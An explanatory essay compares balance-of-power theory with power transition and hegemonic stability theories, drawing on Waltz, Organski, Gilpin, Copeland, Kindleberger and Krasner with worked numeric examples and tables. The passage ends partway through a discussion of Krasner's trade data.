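# Power transition and hegemonic stability theories: does one dominant state keep the peace?

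## The disagreement: does unequal power threaten peace or keep it?

Writers in two related schools, power transition theory and hegemonic stability theory, hold that the world is most orderly when one state is far stronger than any rival, a condition known as preponderance. They were arguing against the older and more familiar balance-of-power theory, in which roughly equal power among rivals deters war and a marked imbalance invites aggression.

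The disagreement matters for policy because each side recommends roughly what the other warns against. *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online textbook on the statistical study of conflict, describes both policies. A government that believes a balance of power keeps the peace should keep up with its peers in military strength and stop any of them from amassing too much. If it believes instead that preponderance keeps the peace, it should hold on to any lead it has and offer rising states concessions as they grow, so that they have less to resent.

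### Anarchy and the fear of unchecked power

Balance-of-power theory starts from anarchy, which in international relations means that no authority stands above states to enforce laws or promises between them, not that there is chaos. If a supplier breaks a contract, a shopkeeper can go to a court backed by the police. A government whose neighbour breaks a treaty can protest, but if the neighbour sends an army, the government's only protection is its own forces and any allies that choose to help.

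Hans Morgenthau was the leading figure after the Second World War in the realist school, which explains world politics by power and interest. He traced the danger to human beings. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Kenneth Waltz writes that Morgenthau named two roots of conflict, the desire for scarce goods and the *animus dominandi*, or desire for power, but drifted towards the second even while discussing the first. If the desire for power has no natural limit, a state will keep pursuing it until opposing power stops it.

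States of very different kinds have all fought wars, so Waltz looked for a cause in the situation they share. His version of the theory assumes only anarchy and states that wish to survive, not an appetite for power. A much stronger neighbour can do a weaker state serious harm, and nobody can hold that neighbour to a promise not to. Its government may be friendly now, but governments and their aims change. The weaker state therefore has reason to arm or find allies now, whatever the neighbour intends. Waltz concluded in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that "unbalanced power, whoever wields it, is a potential danger to others." He found much the same idea in Immanuel Kant, who wrote that a powerful neighbour can injure a weaker country merely by being powerful, before it has done anything.

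When that article appeared, the United States had no rival left, and Waltz meant the argument to apply there too. He thought such dominance should not last, because dominant powers weaken themselves by taking on too many tasks abroad, and because other states worry about their future conduct even when they behave with restraint. One of his examples was the eastward expansion of NATO, the American-led military alliance, in the 1990s. He accepted that President Clinton's officials wanted to nurture young democracies, but the policy still frightened Russia. He thought that fear was justified, since by 1997 the alliance was holding naval exercises with Ukraine in the Black Sea. With the Soviet Union gone, American leaders could discount Russia's reaction with little immediate harm to their country.

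Waltz's historical examples support the claim that other states will try to restore a balance, but they give little support to the further claim that a balance, once restored, keeps the peace. He lists the reactions to Charles V of Spain, Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler, all of whom met resistance in the form of enormous wars. A balance-of-power theorist can reply that the bids for dominance caused those wars. A critic can argue that near-equality caused them, because the bidders were strong enough to hope for victory and their opponents were strong enough to resist. The examples fit both explanations. The claim that states restore balances is also hard to disprove, because Waltz conceded that his theory cannot predict when the balance will return.

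### The rival claim

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued the opposite in his 1958 textbook *World Politics*, and his account became power transition theory. He and Jacek Kugler later wrote that peace "is preserved best when there is an imbalance of national capabilities" between the states that benefit from the existing order and those that do not. In their view, the danger comes when a dissatisfied state becomes as powerful as the leading one. Organski also expected the weaker side to be the aggressor, while a balance-of-power theorist would expect it to be the stronger. He saw the international system as a pyramid headed by one state that had shaped most of the rules, whereas Waltz saw it as anarchic.

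Hegemonic stability theory came out of economics. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that an open world economy needs one country willing to lead it. Robert Gilpin made the related argument that great wars result from fundamental changes in the distribution of power among states. He called the strongest state, which largely sets the rules of the international order, the hegemon. "Dominant power" means the same thing.

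The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Waltz, the best-known theorist in the balance-of-power camp, wrote that balancing is not inevitable and that a hegemonic power may suppress it, as the United States had done in Europe. He took seriously Robert Art's argument that without NATO and American troops, the European states would return to military competition with one another. He also quoted a European diplomat who could accept American leadership but not leadership by another European country. These points make a fair case that preponderance can keep peace within a region.

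### What "unequal power" can mean

Much of the remaining dispute comes from using one phrase for several different things. The simplest is the level of inequality between two states at a given date. Researchers usually measure it by combining each country's shares of the world's military spending, soldiers, iron and steel output, energy use, total population and urban population into an index, then dividing one country's score by the other's. They often say two states are at parity when the weaker has at least 80% of the stronger's power.

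A ratio of this kind contains no information about where the two states stood ten years earlier or where they are heading, so change has to be accounted for separately. Power transition theorists worry most about overtaking, when one state passes another in power.

Concentration of power is a property of the whole system, so it can be high even when some states are nearly equal. France and Germany can be about as strong as each other while the United States is much stronger than both. During the Cold War, two states were far stronger than the rest, so concentration was high even though each had a serious rival. Waltz thought competition was simpler with two great powers than with many, because as the number grows it becomes harder to judge how strong each state is and which coalitions will hold. So even Waltz thought that spreading power among more states would not necessarily make the world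 safer.

Satisfaction, meaning how far a state accepts the existing rules and its share of the benefits, is not a kind of power, but it affects how governments respond to power. American strength alone cannot explain why Polish and Russian leaders responded differently to the same American military in the 1990s. Lech Wałęsa pushed for Poland to join NATO, while many Russians saw the alliance's growth as a broken promise and a threat.

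A hypothetical example shows why the distinctions matter. Suppose that country B has 70% of country A's power, and that D has 70% of C's. At this point, a test that uses only the power ratio treats the two pairs as identical. But if B's power grows by 4% a year and A's by 1%, B catches up with A after about twelve years. If C's power grows by 4% a year and D's by 1%, D falls to roughly half of C's power in the same period.

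Organski would worry about A and B, especially if B dislikes the rules that A has made. A balance-of-power theorist would worry more about C, which is becoming too strong for D to check and may soon start coercing it. Both could be right, because they are concerned with different pairs and different kinds of trouble. A researcher who pooled the two pairs might find that the effects cancelled out and wrongly conclude that power makes no difference.

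### Peace between whom?

The word "peace" needs the same care, because Organski and Gilpin set out to explain the largest wars, those among great powers. Jack Levy, in *War and Peace*, counts only three great-power wars in the twentieth century and arguably none after the Second World War, the longest such peace in 500 years. Any theory of great-power war therefore rests on few cases. As these wars became rarer they became more severe, while warfare in general shifted towards minor powers, regions outside Europe and conflicts within states. The long peace after 1945 does not settle the disagreement either, because the Soviet Union balanced the United States globally, the United States had no equal within the Western alliance, and nuclear weapons arrived at the same time.

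Dominance might keep the great powers at peace and still leave weak states exposed to coercion. Waltz observed that powerful states often get by peaceful means what weaker states must fight for. In one of his examples, the United States sent 23,000 troops to the Dominican Republic within a week, a force so large that in his account its mere presence made a war unnecessary. In another, the United States undermined Salvador Allende, the elected president of Chile, without openly using force. Chile would count as peace in a tally of wars, and so as evidence that preponderance keeps the peace. The people subjected to such interference could reasonably see it as the abuse that balance-of-power theorists warn about.

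Kindleberger was concerned with a different problem, economic disorder. World trade and lending can collapse in peacetime, and thriving trade doesn't rule out war. A leader that supplies economic order can also withdraw it. Waltz gives the example of the Bretton Woods system, the monetary arrangements that the United States had led in building after the Second World War. President Nixon broke with them in 1971, when they no longer suited American interests.

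Even within the study of armed conflict, the answer can depend on whether a researcher asks which country starts a confrontation or which pairs of countries clash at all. *The Balance of Power and War* examines pairs of countries from 1816 to 2014, controlling for distance, shared borders, great-power status and the time since the last clash. It finds that the stronger a country is relative to the other, the more likely it is to start a confrontation, which supports balance-of-power theory. It also finds that lopsided pairs clash less often, which supports Organski. The author presents these results as contradictory and admits not knowing the reason.

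Both findings can be true. Suppose that a hundred evenly matched pairs of states have ten clashes in a decade, and a hundred lopsided pairs have six, five of them started by the stronger state. Inequality then goes with fewer clashes, even though the stronger state usually starts those that occur between unequal states. In the real data both effects are tiny, so the power ratio explains very little of who fights whom. The analysis also leaves out growth rates and satisfaction, and most of its pairs contain no great power. It is more useful for seeing how the two traditions can end up addressing different questions than for understanding the wars Organski had in mind.

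### Two theories from two periods

Looking back on the debate, Kugler and Organski suggested that the two sides disagreed because they had each generalised from their own time. Balance-of-power theorists drew on late nineteenth-century Europe, where several great powers of nearly equal strength went for decades without a general war. Organski wrote in the 1950s, when the United States was well ahead of every other country. In each period it was natural to credit the peace to the existing distribution of power.

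This explanation somewhat oversimplifies the history of the ideas. The Treaty of Utrecht invoked the balance of power in 1713, and the principle served the coalitions against Louis XIV and Napoleon long before the late nineteenth century. The explanation also does not fit Waltz, who restated the case against unbalanced power in 2000, when American primacy was greater than anything Organski had seen in the 1950s. The suspicion about method is sounder, because a few decades of peace under one distribution of power is a single observation, and much else was happening at the time that could also explain the peace. The near-equal Europe that seemed to prove the value of balance also went to war in 1914, after Germany had been gaining on Britain for years, and power transition theorists have since studied that rivalry more than any other.

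## Organski and Gilpin on why wars come when a rival catches up

Organski starts with changes inside the rising country to explain how it gains on another, as Germany gained on Britain. In *Power Transition*, an encyclopedia entry from the 1960s, he argued that countries industrialised at different times and speeds, so one after another rose rapidly in the ranking of states. If they had all industrialised at the same time and pace, each would have become stronger, but power might not have shifted much between them.

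### The pyramid and the three stages of growth

In Organski's pyramid, the great powers sit just below the dominant power, according to a University of Hawaii summary of *Power Transitions*, a 2000 restatement of the theory by Ronald Tammen, Jacek Kugler, Douglas Lemke and colleagues. The great powers help run the system and could also become rivals. Middle powers rank below them and matter mainly in their own regions. The great powers have less influence than the dominant power and receive fewer of the benefits, according to the P2P Foundation's *A. F. K. Organski's Power Transition Theory*, so the government of a fast-growing great power may come to feel its share is too small.

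Organski divided a country's rise into three stages, though he admitted that the real process is continuous. In the stage of potential power, most people live by subsistence farming, the government is inefficient, and ordinary people have little contact with it beyond paying taxes. Such a country may have a huge population and still have little influence abroad. His example was India, which was weak when he wrote, although other governments already showed it some deference because of what it could become.

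During transitional growth, the country industrialises. Output and living standards rise, death rates fall, the central government extends its control, and nationalist feeling is often strong. The country widens its lead over those that still depend on farming and narrows the gap with those that industrialised earlier. How much this disturbs the rest of the world depends on the country's size and how fast it grows. Organski thought the Soviet Union had almost completed this stage.

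In the stage Organski called power maturity, which he thought the United States and western Europe had reached, growth continues but slows. Because power is relative, a mature country can lose ground even if nothing goes wrong. In a race where everyone is moving forward, he wrote, "one may lose simply by slowing down."

The 2000 restatement counts population, productivity and political capacity as the components of power, which helps explain why so few countries become challengers. A small country can become very rich without its total output coming close to the dominant power's. A country with four times the dominant power's population can match its total output once each person produces a quarter as much.

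Organski thought power came mostly from growth at home, so he expected alliances to do little to restore a balance. Before about 1750, many states had roughly similar strength, and kings could change sides when one of them became too strong. Industrialisation then made some states so much stronger than others that changing sides could not offset the difference. Trade and military ties also bound each country to an "international order", a group of states with recognised leaders and rules. No government could leave its order without upheaval at home.

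He probably took this too far. Allies count in his theory, since he weighed the challenger and its allies against the dominant power and its supporters. He ruled out only frequent switching between the two sides. This assumption was roughly right for the American and Soviet blocs of his day, but it fits the years before the First World War badly. Britain reached agreements with Japan, France and Russia between 1902 and 1907, and by 1914 these had greatly changed the odds Germany faced.

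Organski also thought the theory applied only from about 1750 until the whole world had industrialised, perhaps around 2050, and he allowed that balance-of-power theory might better suit the earlier age of kings. He added that automation might give mature countries a new burst of power and prolong their lead, in which case their rivals may never catch up, although he expected automation to destroy the nation-state in the end.

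### Why war needs both parity and dissatisfaction

Organski thought that equal power leads to war only if the attacking government also wants something it cannot get under the existing rules.

A dominant power that is far ahead has little reason to attack another great power, because the existing rules serve it well. A weak challenger may hate the rules, but its leaders can see that they would lose a war. As the challenger grows stronger, its chance of winning improves, even if its grievance stays the same.

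In an invented example, new rules would be worth 100 to a dissatisfied government, and it would lose 30 by fighting a war, whether or not it won. With a 10% chance of victory, its expected gain would be 10, which is less than its losses from fighting. With a 50% chance, its expected gain would be 50, so war has become attractive. Parity would not make war attractive to an equally strong government that is content with the rules and would gain only 10 by rewriting them, because its expected gain would be 5 against the same losses of 30.

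This is how Organski could fit the rise of the United States into his theory. The United States took over world leadership from Britain within the same international order, whereas Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union each led a competing order. The weakness of the argument is that "satisfied" can easily become a label for any rising state that did not fight. If researchers judge a challenger's satisfaction by whether it went to war, no case could count against the theory. They can avoid this circular reasoning only by measuring satisfaction before they know whether war followed.

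Organski's evidence that preponderance keeps the peace was the century of British leadership from 1815 to 1914. Balance-of-power theorists cite decades from the same period as evidence for their own view. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete, because Britain was far ahead in industry and at sea for much of that time, while the main armies on the continent were much more evenly matched.

### Catching up in numbers

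Compound growth determines how quickly a challenger overtakes the dominant power. If the challenger starts with half the dominant power's strength and grows by 6% a year while the dominant power grows by 2%, the ratio of its strength to the dominant power's after *t* years is 0.5 × (1.06 ÷ 1.02)^*t*.

| Year | Dominant power | Challenger | Challenger's share of the dominant power's strength |
|---|---|---|---|
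| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 12 | 127 | 101 | 79% |
| 18 | 143 | 143 | 100% |
| 23 | 158 | 191 | 121% |

The challenger reaches the usual 80% threshold for parity after about 12 years, draws level after 18 and is 20% ahead after 23. By the time it loses its lead, the dominant power is 43% stronger than it was at the start.

The two countries spend between ten and eleven years in the range from 80% to 120%. If the challenger grew by only 4% a year, it would not reach 80% until year 24, and the pair would then spend about 21 years in that range. At 10% growth, they would pass through it in just over five years. A slow rise therefore leaves more time for something to go wrong, but a fast one gives both governments less time to adjust. Organski thought fast growth was more disruptive, but the theory gives no way to calculate which effect is larger.

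The example also assumes that the growth rates hold. If the challenger matured early and its growth slowed to 2% in year 9, it would stay at about 70% of the dominant power's strength and never reach parity. Governments have to guess whether a challenger's growth will last, and one that projects the current trend too far ahead may prepare for an overtaking that never happens.

### Lemke's smaller pyramids

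Organski's pyramid covered the whole world, which left very few overtakings to study. Douglas Lemke extended the idea to regions. WordDisk's online encyclopedia article *Power Transition Theory* describes his model as a set of regional hierarchies inside the global one, each with its own dominant, great and small powers.

Two neighbours can therefore compete to lead their region even though both are far weaker than the United States. By the same reasoning, a local challenger that dislikes the local rules should become dangerous as it draws level with the local leader. Regional contests give researchers many more cases and test the theory in places Organski did not have in mind. But an outside great power may step in to help one side or stop the fight, a difficulty that does not arise at the top of the global pyramid.

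### Gilpin's account of rising costs

Organski explained how challengers grow but said less about why leaders weaken, beyond the slower growth of mature economies. Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) used ideas from economics to explain both. He assumed that a government will try to change the international system when it expects the gains to exceed the costs, and will keep expanding until the costs of further expansion equal the gains. The system is stable when no powerful state expects to profit from changing it. Gilpin assumed that statesmen behave as if they made these calculations, though he did not believe they actually do.

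Gilpin used "system" to mean who holds which territory and spheres of influence, who has the most prestige, how countries divide up production and trade, and what rules they follow. These arrangements tend to reflect the distribution of power at the end of the last great war. Power then shifts because countries grow at different rates, but the arrangements mostly stay the same. As a rising state gets stronger, changing the system takes a smaller share of its resources, so it becomes more likely to try.

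Gilpin called this the law of uneven growth and traced it to Thucydides, the historian of the war between Athens and Sparta in the fifth century BC. He described Organski's theory as a modern and narrower version of it. Organski tied his argument to industrialisation, while Gilpin applied his to ancient Greece, Rome and imperial China.

Meanwhile, leadership becomes harder to afford. The dominant power has to pay for armed forces, support allies, give aid and help keep the world economy running, and none of this adds to its productive capacity. Its allies know that it will defend the existing order for its own sake, so they have little reason to pay their full share. Its techniques spread to other countries, which removes the advantage that put it ahead. At home, growth slows and people come to expect more private consumption and public welfare. If the cost of leadership starts at 5% of national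 income and grows by 4% a year while income grows by 2%, it will reach 10% of income after about 36 years.

The state then has to cut back on protection, consumption or investment, the three categories into which Gilpin divided national income. Neglecting defence invites attack, suppressing consumption causes unrest, and cutting investment weakens the economy that pays for everything else. Gilpin thought governments usually let consumption grow at the expense of the other two. In one of his examples, the seventeenth-century Dutch Republic raised land taxes to pay for its fleets and armies. The taxes pushed up food prices and then wages, which made Dutch goods less competitive. Britain eventually overtook the republic, although the Dutch did not become poorer in absolute terms.

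Gilpin found that the cost of leadership tended to rise in many societies, but a leader whose economy keeps growing quickly may delay this for a long time. His argument depends on the share of income that leadership consumes, and he conceded that military power had come to take a smaller share in the modern world than in the past. He quoted a calculation by Harold and Margaret Sprout that Britain's military spending in the 1860s, adjusted for prices, was only 1–2% of average American spending in the 1950s and early 1960s. The American economy was also far larger, so the difference in spending overstates the difference in the share of income each country spent.

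### What a declining leader can do

The leader's basic problem is that its commitments have outgrown its resources. It can try to raise more resources, cut its costs, or do both. Gilpin discussed the following options.

| Response | How it could help | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Raise taxes or demand tribute from other states | Brings in money | Provokes revolt and reduces investment |
| Inflate the currency or manipulate the terms of trade | Raises money less openly | Causes hardship and, in time, resistance |
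| Innovate and use resources more efficiently | Supports existing commitments at lower cost | Vested interests block reform |
| Fight a preventive war | Weakens the challenger while the leader still has the advantage | Starts events that nobody can control |
| Expand to a more defensible frontier | Lowers the long-term cost of defence | Adds commitments and may speed up the decline |
| Abandon some commitments | Saves money and troops | Signals weakness to allies and rivals |
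| Share the burden with allies or less threatening powers | Frees forces for the main threat | Allies may pay too little, cause new quarrels or change sides |
| Make concessions to the challenger | May satisfy it | May lead to further losses of prestige and position |

Gilpin thought efficiency was the best of these but that few societies managed it, because reform becomes harder as institutions age. Imperial China was an exception and kept its production growing faster than the cost of defence for centuries. He wrote that when reform failed and the choice seemed to be between decline and war, leaders had usually chosen war.

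His own best example suggests the opposite, though. In the 1890s Britain settled a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana on terms that suited the United States, and in effect accepted American primacy in the Caribbean. It allied with Japan in 1902, settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and reached an agreement with Russia in 1907. These agreements let it concentrate on Germany, whose new battle fleet seemed a more immediate danger than anything the other powers were doing.

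Britain thus conceded to one rising power and prepared to fight another during the same period of decline, so its relative weakness cannot explain the difference. Gilpin argues that the other challenges were limited and long-term, while the German one was close at hand and negotiations had failed to stop the naval race. His explanation is close to Organski's distinction between satisfied and dissatisfied challengers, but it depends on how the declining leader judged the threat.

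### Hegemonic war

When the leading state cannot restore the balance by raising more resources or cutting costs, Gilpin expected what he called a hegemonic war. The leading state and its challenger fight directly, almost every other state in the system joins in, and the combatants accept few limits on the means they use. The underlying issue is who will govern the system. The winners redraw borders and rewrite the rules to fit the new distribution of power, and the process begins again.

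Gilpin listed three conditions that usually come before such a war. First, states have run out of empty space and easy opportunities, so one can gain only at another's expense. Second, at least one great power fears that its position will worsen with time. Third, events have begun to escape anyone's control. The third condition fits poorly with the rest of his theory, in which governments weigh gains against costs. Gilpin accepted this, holding that governments choose to go to war but almost never get the war they intended.

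*The Theory of Hegemonic War* (Gilpin, 1988) uses Sparta and Athens as its model. Sparta's position rested on farming and a land army. After the Persian wars, trade and sea power became more important, which favoured Athens, and new walls around Athens removed much of the advantage of Sparta's soldiers. The Spartans could not easily adapt, because they depended on slave labour and feared that outside influence would set off a slave revolt. Eventually they believed that Athens would only grow stronger, and the question became when to fight. Some historians think that Athenian power had already peaked. Gilpin answered that this hardly matters, since the Spartans acted on what they believed.

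That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test with figures on economic output or military spending. If beliefs about the trend can cause a war after the trend has ended, a researcher may measure power correctly and still miss the cause.

It is also hard to say which wars the theory covers. In 1981 Gilpin's modern examples included the Thirty Years' War, the wars of Louis XIV, the wars of the French Revolution and Napoleon, and the two world wars. By 1988 he counted only three modern hegemonic wars. He treated the Second World War as a continuation of the First and left out the wars of Louis XIV, describing European wars in the century and a half after 1648 as limited. There are so few cases that dropping one makes a difference. Gilpin also defined these wars partly by what was at stake in them, so it is not surprising to find that they changed the system.

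Gilpin acknowledged that his theory can't predict who will start a hegemonic war, when it will come or what will follow. He compared it to the theory of evolution, which he thought explains the past without making falsifiable predictions, though biologists would dispute the comparison. He also thought that most wars come from ordinary distrust and escalation and have nothing to do with shifts in power among the leading states. Writing in 1981, he saw a United States under strain and a Soviet Union gaining military strength, but the Cold War ended without the two fighting each other. This doesn't refute him, since he always accepted that peaceful adjustment was possible. But because his theory is consistent with both outcomes, it gives governments little warning of war.

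### Who strikes first

Organski wrote that over the previous hundred years challengers had started the major wars "as they approached, but before they reached, equal power" with the states they challenged. In the worked example above, the attack would come between year 12 and year 18.

Dale Copeland's main objection to both Organski and Gilpin, in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), is that they don't explain why the challenger would not wait. A challenger that attacks in year 12 is still weaker than its opponent. If it waits until year 23, it will be about 20% stronger and can expect to win faster and with fewer losses. Copeland argues that waiting makes sense even if its leaders want status and prestige rather than security, because they would also gain more of these by fighting when they are strongest. By then, they may also be able to get what they want without a war.

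A defender of Organski could reply that governments are impatient, that the challenger's leaders fear an attack before they catch up, or that they doubt their country's growth will last. These replies are reasonable, and Organski's own stages support the last one, since he thought every period of rapid growth comes to an end. But a government that attacks because it expects to stop rising is acting from fear of decline, the motive Copeland substitutes for ambition. Organski and Kugler later dated the world wars to after Germany had overtaken Britain, which doesn't help the original theory much either.

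Gilpin left open which side starts the war. He listed preventive war among the leader's options, but he also argued that a rising state has a growing incentive to change the system, by force if necessary. In 1981 he wrote that the Spartans had started the Peloponnesian War to crush Athens. In 1988 he noted that historians disagree. Most think an Athenian decree against Megara set off the war, but the decree may have been a response to a war that Sparta and its allies had already begun. Any count of which side starts these wars depends on many such judgements.

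In Copeland's own theory, the declining state usually starts the war. He assumes that governments want security and cannot be sure of others' future intentions. A state that is ahead but expects to fall behind may therefore prefer to fight while it can still win. It does not need to be greedy or dislike the existing rules, and Copeland criticises other theories for adding a lust for power or dissatisfaction whenever an attack needs explaining.

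Copeland adds conditions that Organski and Gilpin lack. If there are several great powers, a declining state should attack only if it is much stronger militarily than any one of the others, since it may have to fight a coalition. If there are only two, it can attack when they are about equal, and sometimes even when it is weaker. The danger is greatest if its leaders think the decline will be both steep and impossible to stop. Copeland assesses this by separating military power from economic power and from potential power, meaning resources that a country has yet to develop. A country with the best army but a smaller economy and fewer resources to develop than its rival has good reason to think that its lead is temporary and that an arms race will not save it.

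Germany is the case on which the theories differ most clearly. Organski's followers treat it as the challenger that caught up with Britain. Copeland treats it as the strongest military power in Europe, citing an estimate by his opponents Kugler and William Domke that Germany in 1914 was almost as powerful as Britain, France and Russia combined. In Copeland's view, German leaders went to war in both 1914 and 1939 only after they had concluded that their country was in decline and feared that Russia would overtake it. Germany could be gaining on Britain while losing ground to Russia, so a study of only the top two states may correctly identify a dangerous period but get the motive for war wrong.

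Copeland claims that a declining great power also brought on each of the seven major wars before 1900 that he counts. The pattern is strong if he reads the cases correctly, but like every other claim about these wars, it depends on judgments about who was declining and who started the fighting. Decline by itself is clearly not enough to cause war, since Britain declined relative to the United States and made concessions instead. This is probably consistent with Copeland's conditions, because Britain lacked the military superiority to fight the United States and hold off the European powers as well.

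Who starts these wars affects what a leading state should do. If challengers start them, the leading state can try to satisfy them or stay far enough ahead to deter them. If declining states start them, the leading state's own fear may be the greater danger. A promise of good behaviour from the rising state may not calm that fear, because the rising state will later be strong enough to break its word. Bargaining theorists call this the commitment problem.

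DiCicco and Levy (1999), in *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, assessed Organski's school using the ideas of the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. Lakatos held that scientists in a research programme protect its core assumptions by adjusting the hypotheses around them. The programme progresses if those adjustments lead to new, testable predictions, and it degenerates if they only explain away failures. DiCicco and Levy judged Organski's programme progressive overall, with Lemke's regional hierarchies as an example. But they found signs of degeneration in its treatment of when these wars begin, who starts them and how a shift in power leads to an attack.

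## Kindleberger and the argument that order needs a leader

Gilpin argued that the cost of keeping the world economy running helps weaken a dominant power. Kindleberger studied what happens when no state bears that cost. In *The World in Depression, 1929–1939* (1973), he argued that the Depression spread so far and lasted so long because Britain was no longer able to stabilise the world economy and the United States was able but unwilling to do so.

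*A Really Big Question* (Cohen, 2008) points out that Kindleberger had lived through the Depression and later, at the State Department, helped to design the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for western Europe after the Second World War. He had seen one rich country help to revive the economies of many others, which may explain why he thought the world needed such a country. He wrote that for the world economy to be stable, "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer."

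Kindleberger expected a leader to keep a downturn from lasting for years, not to prevent every shock. *The World in Depression, a Money View* (2015) reproduces a passage in which he blamed the Depression on "considerable latent instability in the system and the absence of a stabilizer."

### What a stabiliser does, and what happened without one

Cohen lists three functions of a stabiliser: keeping its market fairly open to imports, making long-term loans abroad when business is weak, and supplying short-term money in a crisis. Kindleberger's fuller list adds stable exchange rates and coordinated economic policy. Britain did all of this before 1914, according to Basis Point Insight's *Prepare For The Global Euro*. Free trade gave foreign producers a market for "distress goods" they were struggling to sell elsewhere. The City of London supplied capital, the rules of the gold standard kept currencies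 and policies roughly in line, and the Bank of England lent in emergencies.

*The 1930s and the 1980s*, a retrospective by Kindleberger (1988), and *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, by the political scientist Stephen Krasner (1976), show how each function failed after 1929.

| Function | What happened in 1929–33 |
|---|---|
| An open market for distressed goods | President Hoover signed the Hawley-Smoot tariff in June 1930, over the protests of 1,028 economists. More than forty countries retaliated. Britain raised its own tariffs in 1931 and abandoned free trade in 1932. |
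| Steady long-term lending | From 1928 the stock-market boom raised American interest rates and cut off loans to Germany, Australia and Argentina. New foreign bond issues recovered from $80 million in the third quarter of 1929 to $430 million in the second quarter of 1930, but investors were already turning away from risky borrowers. |
| Stable exchange rates | Britain left the gold standard in September 1931 and the United States in 1933. |
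| Coordinated policy | The United States refused to attend the 1932 conference that in effect ended German reparations. President Roosevelt took the dollar off gold before the 1933 world economic conference in London, which upset the assumptions behind the meeting. |
| Lending in a crisis | A financial panic began in Austria in May 1931 and spread to Germany, Britain, Japan and the United States. The Bank of England said it was too weak to lend more to central Europe, and neither the United States nor France stepped in. |

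These failures made one another worse. Kindleberger thought the fall in commodity prices caused much of the damage. Exporters shipped goods such as coffee, copper and rubber to New York, where brokers bought them with bank credit. When the banks cut that credit after the crash, prices fell by 10 to 25%. The exporting countries then earned fewer dollars to repay their debts, just as new loans became harder to get and tariffs began to shut their goods out. Kindleberger called the tariff and the retaliation a disaster once prices were falling, though he thought it absurd to blame the tariff for the stock-market crash.

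Milton Friedman's explanation of the Depression, which stressed American monetary policy, gives an international leader a much smaller role. If the Federal Reserve caused the slump by letting the American money supply collapse, a better central bank might have prevented it without considering the rest of the world. Kindleberger, quoted in an Independent Institute article, called this account "national", reliant on a single cause, and wrong. The two remedies overlap, because if the Federal Reserve had kept American spending up, Americans would also have bought more foreign goods and probably lent more abroad. It is therefore hard to tell from this one case whether the problem was the lack of an international leader or poor American monetary policy.

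### Why a large state pays and small ones don't

Kindleberger treated economic stability as a public good, something everyone can use whether or not they paid for it. His reasoning follows the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

Suppose an emergency lending fund would cost 30 and be worth 100 in total to thirteen states. One large state would receive 40 of that benefit, and the other twelve would receive 5 each. The large state would come out 10 ahead even if it paid the whole bill. A small state that paid the whole bill would lose 25, so its government does better to wait for someone else to pay and still receive its 5.

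Here the cost is 30% of the total benefit, so a state will pay alone only if it receives more than 30% of that benefit. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, adds that large states have more reason to organise contributions from others.

The arrangement can fail suddenly. If the large state's share slips from 40% to 29%, the fund's benefit to the world as a whole is still more than three times its cost, but no state will pay for it alone. Kindleberger saw Britain's position after the First World War in roughly this way. His account of the United States fits the example less well. In the example, a government pays whenever paying is in its country's interest, but American leaders in 1930 either did not see that interest or could not act on it.

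Many of the goods on Kindleberger's list are also not fully public. A government can tax one country's exports and admit another's, and a central bank can choose which foreign banks to lend to. Snidal (1985) argued in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* that the theory holds only where the good at issue is public. General confidence that a panic will be contained is closer to a public good, because even a country that never borrows benefits from it.

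### Leaders that pay and leaders that collect

In Kindleberger's version, the leader bears more than its share of the cost and accepts this as part of its responsibility. Gilpin and Krasner thought the leader served its own national interest and could use threats to make other states open their markets or contribute. Scholars call these the benevolent and coercive versions of the theory.

The two versions differ about what the other states want. Webb and Krasner (1989) explain in *Hegemonic stability theory* that the public-goods argument assumes every country would gain from an open and stable economy and that the only obstacle is getting someone to pay for it. The security argument does not assume this, since a government may refuse a deal that makes its country richer if it makes a dangerous rival richer still.

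In the example, the large state could charge each small one 3 for the fund. It would collect 36, cover the cost of 30 and make a profit of 6 on top of its own benefit of 40. Each small state would still be 2 better off than with no fund. If the charge rose to 6, each small state would lose 1, and the large state would be using the fund to extract tribute. A researcher who recorded only whether the fund existed would see stable leadership in both cases.

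Britain and the United States both mixed the two kinds of leadership. Britain opened its own market to foreign grain, but by Krasner's account it also intervened often in Latin America and forced India into the international economy. After 1945 the United States tolerated Japanese import restrictions and a European customs union to keep these countries on its side in the Cold War. It also used its economic leverage over Britain to end trade preferences between Britain and its empire.

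It is less clear that a leader can discipline smaller states without much harm to itself. Eichengreen (1987) examined this in *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System* with a model of two countries deciding whether to devalue their currencies. A country that devalues raises its own output and lowers the other's, but it also damages the monetary stability that benefits both, and the larger country suffers more of that damage.

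Suppose devaluing gains a country 10, and each devaluation does 40 of damage, shared between the two countries in proportion to their output. If the countries are equal, each bears 20 of the damage, so neither devalues. If one has 90% of their combined output, the small country bears only 4, so it devalues. The large country could win back its lost 10 by devaluing too, but it would suffer a further 36 of damage, so it doesn't. The system is safest in this model when the countries are about the same size. Even if the damage were small enough to tempt both to devalue, each would hold back because it could expect the other to retaliate.

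This counts against the idea that a leader keeps others in line by threatening to retaliate in kind. It counts less against coercion in general, because the leader in the model can only threaten to devalue. A real leader can also threaten to withhold loans, market access or military protection, which may harm it much less than a devaluation would.

### Krasner's test on trade

Krasner tested the coercive version on about a century and a half of trade. He expected a state much larger and more advanced than its partners to want open markets, because trade would raise its income and help it grow while its technological lead lasted. Trade would also give it power over its partners. Losing that trade would hurt a large, advanced economy less than it would hurt them, so the leader could credibly threaten to close its market.

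He counted trade as opening when tariffs fell, trade grew relative to national income, and countries traded less within regional blocs. He measured power by income per head, the size of the economy, and shares of world trade and investment, comparing the leading state with its nearest rival. The argument fitted three of his six periods.

| Period | Position of the leading state | Trade | Did it fit? |
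|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1879 | Britain rising | Opened, though the United States stayed protectionist | Yes |
| 1880–1900 | Britain declining | Closed modestly | Yes |
| 1900–1913 | Britain declining further | Opened | No |
| 1919–1939 | The United States ahead on all four measures | Closed, sharply after 1930 | No |
| 1945–1960 | The United States dominant | Opened | Yes |
| 1960 to the mid-1970s | The United States declining | Stayed open or opened further | No |

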